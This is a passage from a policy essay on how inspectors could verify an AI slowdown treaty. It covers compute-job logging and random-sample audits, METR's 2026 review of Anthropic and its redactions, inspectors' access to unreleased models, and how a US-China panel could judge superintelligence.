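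1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the log also names the owner, the code, the datasets and any AI agents the job started. For inference, it names the model and the account that sent the request, gives the number of tokens, and notes whether the output goes into training. It includes the transcript unless the customer's terms forbid keeping one.
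2. The company converts its different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its capacity was idle. AI tools and employees then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. A safety project that also improves capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, picked at random, with bigger projects more likely to come up.
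4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is more powerful than it looks. If a share f of the compute in the non-capabilities category belongs in the other category, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects exposes the mistake is

1 − (1 − f)^30

That comes to 26% if f is 1%, 79% if it is 5%, and 96% if it is 10%. If f stayed at 1%, there would be a 95% chance of the error turning up within ten disclosures, or twenty weeks. These figures assume that readers can recognise a misclassified project from its description. Larsen and Dean admit that the category is hard to define precisely, so the real chances are lower.

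They also want companies to publish through a channel that punishes false reports, first the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later financial disclosures. They judge the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown that companies had strong reasons to get around, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then. Nobody has built the system, so the figure is an estimate from a design.

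An error of 6% is acceptable for some rules but far too large for others. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company reporting the 15% that Larsen and Dean would allow for capabilities research might actually be using 21%. Under Tadepalli's equation for software progress, a company that had previously used 64% would then advance at about 61% of its former speed instead of 52%, so the cap would still produce most of the intended slowdown.

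The same 6% error would be far too large for enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP on any training run. In a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would leave 6,000 chips unaccounted for, which at 40% of full speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about five days. To notice a run of that size spread over a year, auditors would have to account for all but about 80 of the company's chips. A low training cap therefore needs inspectors who watch individual clusters, as MIRI proposes, and company-wide percentages can only supplement their work.

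Lifland divides the auditors' task into two checks, confirming that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and confirming that it has no hidden compute. The company's logs help only with the first check. For the second, auditors would need the chip counts and power records. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks, including plans that never mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. He has medium confidence in this argument.

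Part of the procedure already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic has agreed to accept outside evaluators who would monitor them. But in the autumn, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives no reason for the decision. A treaty would have to prevent companies from ending a check this way.

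### What METR could see at Anthropic

To enforce a capability threshold, an inspector needs access to the developer's models, including unreleased ones. The best evidence of what a company will show outsiders comes from METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half people on the project from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute. METR called the access unprecedented. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

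*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could analyse the scores Anthropic had recorded but not produce its own. That difference is crucial for an inspector enforcing a ban, because a score depends on how hard the testers tried, and here the company did the testing.

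Most of the METR team supported its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A treaty that banned a doubling in the rate of improvement would have to specify which of these calculations counts.

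The public can't check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic explained that publication could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, even for supporters of a ban, because a report that helped rivals accelerate would defeat its own purpose. Still, outsiders have to trust METR. METR did keep the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where the gaps are.

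The access was still worth having. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. A government that read only public documents would have got a misleading picture.

The terms of outside review varied even within the same autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on a company report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a review that its subject can suppress is worth little to a rival government. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

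Under a treaty, inspectors' right of access can't come from the developer. Inspectors would need to run unreleased models with the refusals removed, and to post-train copies of unfinished ones. They would send full results to both governments in confidence and publish a short verdict. Deeper access makes tests more accurate but also makes the model easier to steal, so the tests would have to run in the developer's data centre or a shared one.

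Recent pledges in Washington fall well short of this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Checking pretraining loss requires narrower access. An inspector would still have to run the developer's model, but would not need to write tasks, time human experts on them or get the model to perform at its best.

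### A panel to judge superintelligence

No instrument measures whether a system is superintelligent. Inspectors can gather test scores, training records and interviews, but someone then has to decide whether the system meets the ban's definition. If that definition is verbal, outsiders can check only the decision process, so the treaty has to specify who decides and how. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned for AGI never had to make a decision, so it provides no example to follow.

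The obvious difficulty is choosing the panel's members. Trade disputes and commercial arbitrations often use panels on which neither side can choose a majority. For an AI panel, the US and China might each nominate four members, and those eight would choose a ninth. Many of the best-qualified candidates would have ties to the companies they judged. METR ran into this on a small scale when Anthropic offered a job to a member of its team. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Panel members could be required to declare such contacts and to stay out of the industry for some years after they leave.

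A treaty should pay for its panel, and for the compute the panel uses, out of a common fund, so that the panel doesn't depend on money from the companies it inspects. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of model credits paid for by OpenAI, the company under investigation. It also describes a California bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

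The voting rule would probably influence verdicts more than the definition does. Suppose the members usually side with the government that nominated them. If a simple majority decides, the ninth member settles every contested case. If forbidding a system takes seven votes, the four members from the developer's side can prevent it. If permitting one takes seven votes, the four members from the rival's side can block any project, including a harmless one. For a ban meant to prevent an irreversible disaster, requiring seven votes to permit is the safer choice. Each government would have some reason to block sparingly, because its own projects would come before the same panel.

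The panel would also do better with narrow questions. Members could vote separately on whether the system outperforms the best available specialists in each field on an agreed list, whether it can do so with tools its owner could easily attach, and whether it can run a long research project without help. The treaty would state which combination of answers makes a system illegal. If members gave written reasons, including dissents, later panels could follow earlier decisions and other governments could see if a member had ignored evidence.

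The drafters could test such a panel beforehand by having its members judge a dozen existing models separately, from the same evidence, and compare verdicts. If the members disagreed on four of the twelve, the drafters would learn that the definition was too loose while they could still change it. Some disagreement is certain. METR's staff were not unanimous even on a question with a numerical answer, after studying the same data about a single company.

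A panel is also slow. METR needed eleven weeks, during which the best models' time horizon would grow by about 60% if it doubles every 3.6 months. The treaty would therefore have to freeze a system, and any training that builds on it, from the moment an inspector refers the system to the panel.

| Line | Evidence an inspector needs | Access needed | Earliest moment of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
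| Cap on training compute | chip counts, power use, records or measurements of what the chips did | chip factories, sales records and data centres, but not the model's parameters | before the run, when someone assembles the chips |
| Cap on the share of compute for capabilities research | job logs, a random sample of projects, proof that no chips are missing from the logs | company records, code and staff | about two weeks after the breach, with fortnightly reports |
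| Limit on pretraining loss | the model's loss on a text the developer has not seen | permission to run the partly trained model | during pretraining |
| Capability threshold | scores from the inspector's own tests | the unreleased model without refusals, and permission to post-train copies | during training, from unfinished versions, though less reliably than after post-training |
| Verbal definition of superintelligence | a panel's reasoned verdict on test results and records | everything a capability test needs, plus interviews with staff | when the panel rules, probably after the system exists |
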